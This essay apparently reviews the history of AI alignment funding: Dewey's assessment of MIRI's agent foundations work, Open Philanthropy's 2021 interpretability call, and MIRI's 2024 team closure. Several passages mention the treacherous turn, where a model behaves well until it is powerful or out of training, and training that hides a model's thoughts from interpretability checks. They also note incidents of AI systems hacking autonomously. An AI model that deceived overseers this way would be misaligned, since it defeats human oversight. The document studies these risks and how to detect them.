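Dewey thought the most promising approach was an alternative to HRAD that he called "learning to reason from humans", a view that relied heavily on Paul Christiano's writing. Machine learning usually trains a system to produce good outputs, using whatever internal methods it develops. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning directly, with people demonstrating good reasoning or giving feedback on the system's reasoning. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations, or actions that might do great harm, and consult people before going ahead.

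Dewey did not think this was many orders of magnitude harder than the learning tasks AI systems were already good at. He didn't think the system needed to imitate human judgment perfectly, and would have been much more sceptical if it had. He quoted Christiano's argument that even the vaguest understanding is enough to work out that users don't want to be killed. A system that was roughly right about human preferences would ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, which would help it correct its remaining errors.

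Dewey also expected the approach to cope better with surprises. HRAD would require researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone built the system. A system that learned from people could pick up their rules of thumb and sanity checks, including for problems nobody had formalized. If the lack of a theory turned out to be dangerous, some earlier, weaker systems would probably fail in informative ways, and researchers could return to the theory then. He was fairly sure that these early failures wouldn't reveal every problem. A system might behave well while it was weak and stop behaving well once it was powerful enough, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

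Wei Dai, who had done early work on decision theory, objected that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He also asked how an AI that avoided dangerous techniques could compete with one that used them. Christiano agreed that his approach had received less scrutiny, but said he was already writing code that people could criticize. He also thought MIRI would run into many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for instance, have reliability problems similar to machine learning's, and one promising remedy was to find ways to look inside otherwise opaque hypotheses. Christiano expected this to be useful for machine learning models too.

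### How the credences fit together

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI | About 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, if researchers did little other alignment work | About 20% |
| Other research, especially learning from humans, looks more promising than HRAD | About 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, once other research is taken into account | About 10% |

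Dewey's 75% is his confidence that learning from humans is a better bet than HRAD. Multiplying 20% by 25% to get 5% would be right only if the 75% were the chance that other research would make HRAD unnecessary. Learning from humans could be the better bet and still fail, in which case HRAD might be badly needed. Christiano himself put the chance that his overall approach could work at about 50-50. Dewey's drop from 20% to 10% suggests he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

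He lowered his estimate from 25% to 20% because of both his doubts about applicability and the lack of advocates, again without multiplying probabilities. He didn't go too low because MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and knowledgeable about AI risk, were optimistic. He thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

Both the 20% and the 10% are also conditional on HRAD reaching maturity. Dewey did not estimate how likely that was, so his 10% is not the chance that a grant to MIRI would prove useful.

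### Why a 10% chance could justify a grant

To get from his 10% to a view about funding, Dewey considered three more things.

- **Field-building value.** He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI. HRAD was a poor way to attract them, because few AI researchers were interested in it.
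- **Replaceability.** Other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment work. If it proved important, Open Philanthropy's support would have made a real difference.
- **Readiness to absorb money.** MIRI could expand its programme if it had more funds. Other technical safety work generally needed a lot of staff time as well.

Funding a neglected theory can be a better use of money than funding a popular empirical agenda that is more likely to help. As a made-up example, suppose a funder has $1 million and the theory has a 10% chance of helping if it matures. Because the theory has few other funders, the money raises its chance of maturing in time by 1 percentage point. The expected gain is 10% of that, or 0.1 points. The empirical agenda has a 40% chance of helping if it matures, but it has many other funders, so the same money raises its chance of maturing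 in time by only 0.1 points, for an expected gain of 0.04 points.

Suppose the grant to the popular agenda also attracts new researchers, whose later work adds another 0.1 points. That raises the grant's total to 0.14 points and puts it ahead. Some of that lead will disappear if the funder's staff have to spend months finding suitable projects.

Dewey came to favour funding some HRAD work, enough to keep gathering evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI and to give other researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates. He thought MIRI's existing size was "approximately right" for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. He didn't derive that size from the 10%. One commenter suspected that he would have had the same intuition if MIRI had been half or twice as big. The commenter added that as many people as were available should work on a topic if it had a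 10% chance of being instrumental in averting an existential catastrophe.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, criticizes Dewey's reasoning in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026). He argues that although MIRI's size may have seemed right in 2017, the rest of the field was growing very fast, and MIRI became a small niche in the field it had founded. By Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2017 included $30 million for OpenAI, almost $10 million for university groups and $3.75 million for MIRI. He also accuses Dewey of deferring to the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Ngo discloses that he now works on agent foundations himself and says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

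His point about size is fair, although Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI kept growing until 2020. The charge of deference is only partly right. What machine learning researchers find interesting matters if a grant is meant to attract them, whether or not they have good taste. When Dewey used the lack of advocates as evidence about HRAD itself, he relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, who did take the risks seriously. But he counted the lack of advocates twice, once in his credence and again under field-building. That can be legitimate because the two judgments are separate, but a mistake by the wider field would have counted against HRAD twice.

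### What large language models changed

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text and then adjusted, usually with human feedback. Their success has removed much of the uncertainty that kept Dewey's 25% as high as it was. The most capable AI systems are still deep neural networks, and developers built them without a theory of ideal reasoning. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo agrees that events have vindicated Christiano's idea of "prosaic" AGI, meaning AI of roughly human generality built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. By Dewey's own reasoning, the chance that HRAD will apply to the first advanced systems should now be lower than 25%. In the comments on Ngo's retrospective, one early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the field had little connection to the alignment of the AI now in development, and called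 it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

The models also support Christiano's point that a rough understanding of people isn't hard to acquire. Dewey had expected this, writing in the comments on his memo that capable systems would very probably be able to model human preferences, and that the main difficulties would be motivation and reliability. The evidence on motivation and reliability is mixed. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that some earlier worries don't apply to language models, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work of alignment is done.

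Developers also haven't really tried the method Dewey preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, people typically compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Dewey wanted people to approve the reasoning that led to the answer. Ngo describes a similar gap at OpenAI, where Christiano's theoretical case relied on the safety of imitating people, but the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. A helpful chatbot is therefore only weak evidence that learning to reason from humans would be safe.

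The success of language models is even weaker evidence about MIRI's main claim. It shows that people can build very capable AI without HRAD, but MIRI argued that they would struggle to align it. When a commenter on Ngo's retrospective claimed that technical AI safety had become surprisingly good, Ngo pointed to recent incidents of autonomous hacking by AI systems. Dewey hoped researchers would learn from early, visible failures like these. The incidents also fit Soares's prediction that a team might easily see that its system was misaligned without knowing how to fix it, but they don't show that HRAD would provide the fix.

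The theory could still matter in another way. Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both saw an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch. He hopes to use that understanding to align neural networks that others built without it. Deep learning's success doesn't rule this out, but Dewey's demand for a worked example applies here too, and it is more pressing now that there are so many powerful systems to try the theory on.

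The memo makes a much stronger case against agent foundations than for interpretability, because Dewey compared HRAD with learning from humans. His argument about field-building also applies to interpretability, which studies the kind of system that machine learning researchers already work on. But his argument about replaceability counts against funding it, because AI companies employ interpretability researchers and would probably pay for some of the work anyway.

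## The 2021 call for interpretability proposals

Dewey's 2017 memo made no real case for interpretability. Open Philanthropy published a case for it in October 2021, in a call for proposals that also covered three other topics. A call can change what researchers work on, because those who need money can plan projects to fit it.

### The terms of the call

Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 review of MIRI, ran the call with his colleague Asya Bergal. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited projects that worked with deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers. Each project had to fit one of four directions:

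- measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that score well in ways their designers never intended
- better techniques for human feedback, for tasks that people find too difficult or slow to judge
- interpretability
- truthful and honest AI, which avoids false statements and accurately reports what it believes

Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years, and could ask for more if they explained why. Applicants had to describe the steps they planned, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would make a catastrophe less likely. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones.

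The deep learning requirement and the fixed list of directions each excluded agent foundations. A project on how an idealized reasoner should handle logical uncertainty, for example, would have met neither. Beckstead and Bergal explained that they were focusing on scenarios in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They didn't claim that other research was worthless. When a commenter on the August draft asked about work that would apply equally to other kinds of AI, Open Philanthropy replied that it could fund such work within the listed directions, but would judge it by how well it addressed the problems of deep learning. It described the call as "an experiment" and asked for suggestions.

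Conceptual work was still eligible. Under the heading of truthful and honest AI, applicants could propose new definitions and concepts if these would be useful for machine learning research. Agent foundations work did not meet that condition, largely because it was not designed to.

The other terms suited experiments better, but a theorist could have met them. A mathematician can name a theorem as the hoped-for outcome and write three pages every six months. But if the mathematician hasn't found a proof yet, the funder learns little from those pages about whether one is close. Two years without renewal is also short for problems that MIRI had worked on full-time since 2013. In a draft of the application form, Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use more computing power than academic grants typically pay for, but extra computing power is of little use to someone proving theorems.

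The exclusion applied only to this call. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to MIRI from February 2020 was still running when the call came out. The call is good evidence of what research Open Philanthropy wanted more of, but much weaker evidence that it no longer wanted to fund theorists.

### Olah's safety argument

*Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) gives the full description of that direction. Chris Olah, one of the four advisors in the 2016 review, wrote it with some feedback from Bergal and Beckstead. Open Philanthropy thus let the field's best-known advocate define what counted as good work in it. MIRI, by contrast, chose the papers for its own review, but other people set the standard. Olah was frank about his field's weaknesses, but an advocate is still unlikely to choose a standard that makes his field look bad.

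Olah's argument begins with the limits of testing. Testing will catch some safety problems, because developers can anticipate them or see them in a model's behaviour, and he thought it reasonable to hope that human feedback would fix these. There was no comparably clear plan for problems that nobody thinks to test for. Even an anticipated problem may stay hidden, because a model can behave well in training and then fail in a new situation. At worst, the model behaves well on purpose until training is over, a scenario Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

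Programmers have a similar problem with ordinary software and deal with it partly by reading the code, where a reviewer may notice a mistake that no test was designed to catch. Nobody can review a neural network this way by default, because training produces only a mass of numbers. Olah compared these numbers to the low-level instructions of a complicated program. If researchers could translate them back into an algorithm that people can follow, auditors might catch unanticipated problems as they do in code.

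Soares and Fallenstein's case for agent foundations started from the same doubt about testing. They concluded that designers need a theory of what they are building, whereas Olah proposed inspecting systems after they were trained.

His evidence that inspecting a network could reveal surprises came from CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some related to race, gender, religion, pregnancy, mental health and physical disability. One neuron related to LGBT topics raised the probability of the phrase "I feel accepted", and one related to Asian culture raised the probability of "I feel pressured". Because research on bias tended to concentrate on a few categories such as race and gender, a standard test might have missed some of what they found.

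It is a modest proof of concept. Anyone who had thought of pregnancy could have tested for it without looking inside the model, and CLIP was not concealing anything. Deliberate deception would be a much harder case. Olah listed it among the questions he particularly wanted researchers to study, and noted that defining it would be part of the work. Deception could mean that a model represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. A stricter definition would also require the model to represent a listener it was trying to mislead. Even this programme of experiments therefore needed some conceptual research.

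### What would count as understanding a network

Olah expected most proposals to resemble the Circuits articles, the series that began with *Zoom In*, but he was open to anything that met six requirements:

1. The research should translate a network's parameters, which are mostly its weights, into algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous account of a small part of a model is better than a looser account of the whole.
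3. The method should be able to discover algorithms that nobody expected.
4. It should work on standard, widely used networks.
5. It should have a plausible path to a complete understanding of a network.
6. It should plausibly get there with enough human effort, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

The third requirement comes directly from the safety argument, because a method that finds only what researchers already have in mind will miss the same problems that testing misses. The last two are predictions about the method's future. A grantmaker could not verify them by reading a proposal, just as they could not verify that MIRI's theory would one day apply to real AI, and Olah asked only that the predictions be plausible.

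The long-term target was to "fully reverse engineer" one modern network. Nobody had done this for any non-trivial network, and Olah proposed three definitions of what it would mean. The car detector in InceptionV1, the network from *Zoom In* that classifies photographs, helps illustrate them.

Unit 373 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects wheels, and unit 447 in the next layer detects cars. The car detector processes one patch of the image at a time. A small grid of weights connects the two units, with one weight for each position in the patch. Each weight determines how much a wheel in that position adds to or subtracts from the car detector's total.

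Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the grid is three by three, with weights of +2 along the bottom row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the top. A car with one wheel at the bottom left and one at the bottom right contributes 2 + 2 = 4. If somebody turns the picture upside down, the wheels contribute −1 − 1 = −2, and the detector is less likely to respond. Olah's definitions would apply as follows:

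- **Proof by induction.** Researchers assume that the wheel and window detectors really detect wheels and windows, and show that the weights combine them into a car detector. If they can do this for every neuron, layer by layer, they have explained the whole network. Olah thought the same process could verify some claims about safety.
- **An explanation of every parameter.** A car's wheels are underneath it, so only the weights in the bottom row should be positive. Ideally, the theory would also predict weights that nobody had looked at, or the effect of changing them. Olah warned that the effects of a change are often not simple, even when researchers fully understand the circuit.
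- **A handwritten copy.** Someone who knows the theory sets all the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and reproduces the network.

The position of a car's wheels explains where the positive weights are, but not how large they are. A bottom row of +0.2 weights would fit the explanation as well as a row of +2 weights, but would make the detector respond far less to wheels. Writing the weights by hand is a stricter test because the researcher has to choose a value for each one.

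According to Olah, researchers had roughly met all three definitions for the circuit that detects curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve neurons by hand and compared them with the natural ones on synthetic curves of many sizes and angles. The responses were approximately the same.

### Why circuits were easier to price than theorems

Olah gave funders two measures of progress. InceptionV1 was by far the best-understood neural network, and researchers had explained about 30% of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, the curve circuit, had about 50,000 parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released the year before, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many.

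He considered this gap the main weakness of the approach. One way to narrow it is to find patterns that let a single explanation cover many neurons. Curve detectors for different angles are roughly rotated copies of one another, so a researcher who understands one largely understands the rest. Symmetries like this can simplify circuits in the early layers of image networks by a factor of up to 50. With the same reduction, GPT-3 would still be 70,000 times larger than the curve circuit. Olah was particularly interested in proposals for studying larger models.

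Individual circuits were attractive to newcomers. Olah wrote that studying new ones carried "comparatively low research risk", since a researcher could reliably find a new feature, work out how the network computes it, and get a fairly interesting result. He meant the risk that a project would produce nothing worth reporting, not the risk that the whole programme would fail to make AI safer. Explaining one neuron after another leads to full understanding only if people can understand every feature, and he admitted that this assumption was "doing a lot of work". He also thought that a full account of one modern network would still be far from the final goal, a general method for networks of any size.

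Still, a grantmaker can use these numbers to estimate costs and track progress. If a $500,000 project explains another 5% of InceptionV1's neurons, each percentage point costs $100,000, and explaining the remaining 65% at the same rate would cost $6.5 million. This estimate is crude, and too low if researchers explained the easiest neurons first, but the funder can check after six months whether the project is on course.

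The nearest equivalent in agent foundations is probably the list of seventeen properties that MIRI collected for a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. MIRI's logical induction algorithm has twelve of them, or about 70%, which is a higher figure than 30% of a network. But nearly all of the twelve followed from one idea, so a funder could not use the figure to estimate how much money the other five would take, or whether any amount would be enough. Another possible milestone is a satisfactory decision theory that provably takes the $10 bill in Demski and Garrabrant's example. Logicians could check the proof, but a funder could not tell from it how much closer anyone was to a safe AI.

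Before funding work on a theorem, a funder has to estimate how likely it is to be proved during the grant, how likely it is to apply to real systems, and how much it would help if it did. The 2016 reviewers had disagreed about how hard even finished results were to derive, and Dewey said he was unsure of his estimate of whether MIRI's theory would apply.

Theorems have the advantage of holding for every system that satisfies their assumptions, while a map of InceptionV1, a network from 2014, could be worthless for the next kind of network. Olah answered that features and circuits are often universal, so each one gives researchers a start on future models. Only a year earlier, though, he and his colleagues had described their evidence for this as anecdotal. If circuits did not carry over, understanding each new network would not take less work than the last.

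### Whether counting neurons measures safety

The 30% figure measures progress towards a complete explanation, and safety need not increase proportionally. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have an independent 30% chance of understanding each one. They will almost certainly understand at least one, which may be a useful clue, but their chance of understanding all 20 is about one in 29 billion. Even with a 90% chance for each neuron, their chance of understanding all 20 would be only 12%.

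Researchers also don't pick neurons at random. They may well start with the ones that are easiest to explain, and the dangerous ones could be among the rest. Paul Christiano, another of the 2016 advisors, raised a related worry in his response to the call, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). As models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand and their least interpretable parts get harder. He feared that researchers would move to larger models too soon, when in some sense they should be aiming at the hardest parts.

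Neurons with several meanings make the count even less reliable. Olah gave the example of an auditor checking a model for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor will probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the link could be between wheels and cars. Researchers could list every meaning of both neurons, and so count them as understood, without knowing whether the model was biased.

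Olah's hopes for larger models suggest a better measure, which is whether researchers understand the parts of a network that matter for safety. He imagined a future team finding that all of a language model's social reasoning takes place in 0.1% of the network, so that any attempt to mislead people would show up there. A team that understood this part would know more about deception than one that had explained 30% of the neurons elsewhere. The percentage of neurons explained is therefore a poor guide to safety until it is close to 100, unless researchers already know which parts matter.

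Christiano favoured another test, in which researchers replace part of a network with an algorithm they fully understand and see whether performance suffers. Cammarata and colleagues had made a first attempt. Switching off a set of curve neurons reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting their handwritten version recovered about half of the loss. Christiano thought a successful replacement would be stronger evidence than people had for anything else they thought they knew about neural networks. But he called the curve-neuron result preliminary. The sample was small, and switching neurons off might be so damaging that even a crude substitute would recover half the loss. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest circuits to replace.

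Replacement is a better test than counting because an explanation that is wrong about what the neurons do will usually make the network worse. But the test can miss behaviour that only a very rare input triggers, such as a treacherous turn, because leaving that behaviour out of the explanation hardly changes accuracy on ordinary images.

### Christiano's change of mind

Despite these doubts, Christiano strongly supported the call. He was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit. He feared that a powerful AI might do something deliberately destructive, and thought this would be unlikely to surprise people who had a reasonably complete account of how the system was thinking. Even a partial account could help settle disputes about when models would become dangerous. Many plans for training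 safe AI also relied on interpretability at some stage.

He worried about developers using interpretability to train a model until it no longer appears to have certain thoughts, because the training would end up hiding those thoughts. He didn't know whether any interpretability method would still work under such training, but he thought a warning would be valuable anyway.

He was less concerned than Olah about scale. He thought researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, and that it made little sense to worry about large networks until they did. If people could learn to explain small pieces thoroughly, there was a good chance that they could automate the steps cheaply. He said he would change his mind if researchers explained many circuits but the work got no easier and they learned nothing general. That test is useful to a funder because it considers whether each new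 circuit takes less effort to explain than the last, and not just how many have been explained.

Christiano described his comments as off-the-cuff and said he was no expert in the area, so his endorsement is weaker evidence than a specialist's review. But he had been the advisor most sympathetic to MIRI in 2016, so a dislike of theory is unlikely to explain his enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy had increased MIRI's funding in 2017 largely because one respected researcher praised logical induction, and by the same standard it had reason to take Christiano's change of mind seriously.

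He doubted one of Olah's central hopes, however. He expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" that involve unfamiliar concepts and make sense only alongside many other neurons, just as a single transistor in a computer has no simple meaning of its own. He thought researchers might still write an understandable program that performed as well as the network, but that they would not do so by labeling each neuron.

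### The grants of April 2022

Open Philanthropy announced the results as a single award, dated April 2022. It has revised the page since, so different copies give different totals.

| Version of the page | Total | Interpretability recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
| Updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Surya Ganguli, Grosse |
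| Updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse, Yonatan Belinkov |

Open Philanthropy published the original version, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, in 2022. By March 2024, it had added Ganguli and two recipients in other directions, and had dropped MacDiarmid, Wang and the two others listed without an institution. The latest version, Good Ventures' page of the same name, adds only Belinkov.

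New recipients probably account for much of the $2.1 million increase, but no version gives a figure for each person. The dates of the updates also don't reliably show when people received money. Belinkov's university, Technion, announced his joint award with Bau for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of AI" in *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023), more than two years before an update added his name.

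Interpretability accounted for six of the 24 recipients in both the 2022 version of the list and the latest, fewer than either human feedback or truthful AI. The six on the latest list all worked at universities, where they could train students. This fits Dewey's view that most of the value of such grants would come from drawing more people into the field. Northeastern University received a further $562,128 over two years for Bau's work on interpreting large language models.

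At the call's usual limit of $1 million each, six interpretability projects would have received at most $6 million, less than the $7.7 million that MIRI alone had received in 2020. Open Philanthropy's preference for interpretability in 2022 therefore showed more in its open application process than in the amount it spent. A newcomer could use a published list of problems and a form to apply for funding to study circuits, but had to look elsewhere for funding to study logical uncertainty.

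## MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team in 2024

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals did not cover agent foundations, but MIRI still employed a team to work on it. MIRI closed that team in June 2024. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had come to doubt that its work would produce significant results in time. MIRI did not attribute the decision to any outside funder.

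### From theory to advocacy

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering, and kept most of the results private. According to Soares's account in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he had hoped to find a practical way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps. The programme was closer to building AI than agent foundations was, but it still avoided the method behind nearly all current AI.

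By December 2020 Soares thought the project had "largely failed", and he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because progress was slow. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, so a group moving too slowly to meet it should drop its project and look for one with a real chance. Four years later, MIRI's leaders gave much the same reason for closing the agent foundations team.

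Agent foundations had continued on a smaller scale alongside the new programme, and MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary and a fixed channel to the outside world. In this framework, a robot's battery can count as part of the robot or part of its surroundings, depending on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a method of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth, such as the character Emmy, who is too small to hold a full model of her world.

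MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. A MIRI employee later said that during this time it made sure someone funded any unfunded idea with even a "tiny scrap of hope", and that it would have reorganized itself around an idea with a significant amount of hope. MIRI found no idea that promising, but it kept paying its researchers to follow their own directions.

In 2023, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and politicians and the public took the risk of human extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research from then on. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The announcement also said that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research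 team, but five months later the agent foundations researchers were leaving.

### The decision and MIRI's finances

In its June newsletter, MIRI wrote that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. AI had advanced so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky were "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

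MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or using fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives donations for an independent project and handles its administration. MIRI already sponsored AI Impacts this way. The newsletter says only that parting ways "made the most sense", without explaining why MIRI decided against sponsorship.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for the closure. According to MIRI (2024), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. The outlook was somewhat worse when MIRI decided to close the team, because earlier in 2024 it had expected to end the year with less than two years' reserves. Its investments then did well, and it spent less than planned, possibly in part because the team had gone.

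Suppose the team cost $1 million a year, a made-up figure. Keeping it for the second half of 2024 would have reduced the reserves to $15.5 million. MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and the team would have raised that to about $7.75 million. The reserves would still have lasted two years, MIRI's target.

Fiscal sponsorship would have cost even less, because earmarked donations would have paid for the team. MIRI decided against it, which is the best evidence that its leaders were not simply trying to save money.

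Money still had some influence on the choice. MIRI was hiring for its communications and governance teams, and it did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund advocacy. Each researcher it kept would have left less money for the new work. MIRI later held a fundraiser at the end of 2025, in which small donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, on top of the $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Although its reserves had roughly tripled, MIRI wrote about new hires and ambitious plans without mentioning a restart of the agent foundations team.

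### What MIRI's leaders had given up on

People sometimes treat the closure as MIRI's judgment that agent foundations had failed. That judgment could mean several things, with different consequences for other potential funders.

| Possible claim | What a funder who believed it should do | MIRI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| The problems don't matter | Stop funding work on them | Rejected |
| Researchers probably can't solve them in time | Fund them only as a bet on a later deadline | Asserted |
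| This team wasn't solving them | Look for other people to work on them | Not asserted |

The newsletter called the team's subject one of the most crucial challenges facing humanity and some of the team's work "stellar". This praise is weak evidence of the research's quality, since few organizations criticize departing colleagues in a farewell notice. MIRI's view of alignment research in general is more informative. It had concluded that this research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and elsewhere in the field.

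That judgment covers interpretability as well. MIRI had already written in 2020 that its research leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals, and that its next plans were unlikely to resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore did not adopt Open Philanthropy's view. Daniel Dewey had doubted that the theory would apply to real AI systems and wanted more work on machine learning, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky thought nobody's technical research was likely to be ready in time and wanted governments to stop the race.

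During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which of its past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time. The employee wrote that the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee thought a larger research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had produced essentially nothing.

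This is a fair claim about influence, but ideas can change how researchers talk about agents without making any AI system safer, and the employee offered no measure that would settle the donor's question. The employee also wrote that MIRI suited donors who were happy to pay for a variety of experiments without a full justification of each, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less. Open Philanthropy had wanted evidence that outsiders could check since its 2016 review, and MIRI was still looking for donors who didn't need such evidence.

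### The argument from short timelines

By the autumn of 2023, MIRI had worked on agent foundations for about a decade. That autumn, it polled most of its researchers on how soon they expected artificial general intelligence. The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's answer of 52.

A hypothetical example shows why this was discouraging. Suppose the theory needs another 20 years at its current pace, and dangerous AI is nine years away. A donor who doubles the pace cuts the 20 years to ten, so the theory still arrives a year too late and the donation brings no safety benefit.

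The conclusion is less certain if the dates are uncertain. If the theory needs 20 years at its current pace, and there is a 10% chance that the AI takes longer than that, then the theory has a 10% chance of being ready in time. Whether that chance is worth funding depends on how else the money could be used. MIRI described its alternative, policy work, as very unlikely to succeed, and chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. MIRI was therefore comparing small chances, and someone with slightly different estimates could reasonably have kept the team.

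The 20-year figure in the example is also hard to estimate because theory can advance in jumps, as it did with logical induction. A few years without a similar result may be little help in predicting when the next one will come.

AI might also speed up the theory. *AFFINE* (2026), a retrospective on a seminar in alignment theory, argues that AI systems are becoming very good at well-specified problems with easily checked answers, including technical mathematics, but are likely to remain worse at deciding what the problem is. If so, people who can ask the right questions will be scarce, and it makes sense to train them now. The retrospective quotes Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency* and another member of the closed team, who felt that a recent Claude model had let him "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way.

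A funder can't tell from one researcher's impression how many years the theory still needs, and the AI systems that would speed up the mathematics are also getting better at AI research, which brings the deadline closer. But if those systems do speed up the mathematics, faster AI progress isn't purely a reason to give up on theory, as MIRI's newsletter implied it was.

### Whether a pause would need the theory

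One reader of the June newsletter was surprised for a different reason. A pause in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, so the reader asked why an organization campaigning for a pause would refuse even to sponsor research on problems it thought people had to solve.

With the numbers above, a two-year pause would move the deadline from nine years to eleven. At the current pace, the theory would still need 20 years, so the pause alone would not help. At double the pace, it would be ready after ten years, which is soon enough only with the pause. Another commenter made the point more generally, writing that the aim should be to maximize the product of the delay and the rate of new insights into alignment.

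Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to use the pause differently. According to MIRI's January strategy, both thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the much smarter people who resulted. The pause would therefore not be mainly for today's theorists. The reader had anticipated something like this and replied that those smarter people would surely want as much earlier work as possible. They probably would, but they might need only months to redo what had taken MIRI ten years, which would make the earlier work much less useful than it seems.

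In response to the objection, a MIRI employee said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened. But its leaders did not have enough hope "in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, although the employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

The employee's answer goes further than the newsletter, suggesting that MIRI's leaders also thought agent foundations was less promising than some other approaches, even with more time. If a shortage of time had been the only problem, agent foundations would have been an obvious project to keep for a long pause. This is only one employee's account of what the leaders believed, but it explains the refusal to sponsor the team better than the shortage of time does.

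Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications team and left in early 2026, later defended MIRI's overall position in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*. She wrote that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, though it was now a much smaller part of its work. She added that nobody at MIRI wanted to halt AI forever, so the world would eventually need a technical solution. When she wrote this, she had already moved into alignment research herself.

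The objection is a good argument for someone to fund theory during a campaign for a pause, but not necessarily for MIRI to do it. A commenter who was helping the departing researchers at first thought the closure was a really bad move and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money independently and set their own agenda. At MIRI they would have worked for people who had little hope for their research. Much then depended on whether anyone would fund the new organization.

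### What became of the researchers

Demski had no funding lined up. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on 8 August 2024, he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the closure, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his year. He set up a Patreon page, and one reader promptly signed up to give $500 a month.

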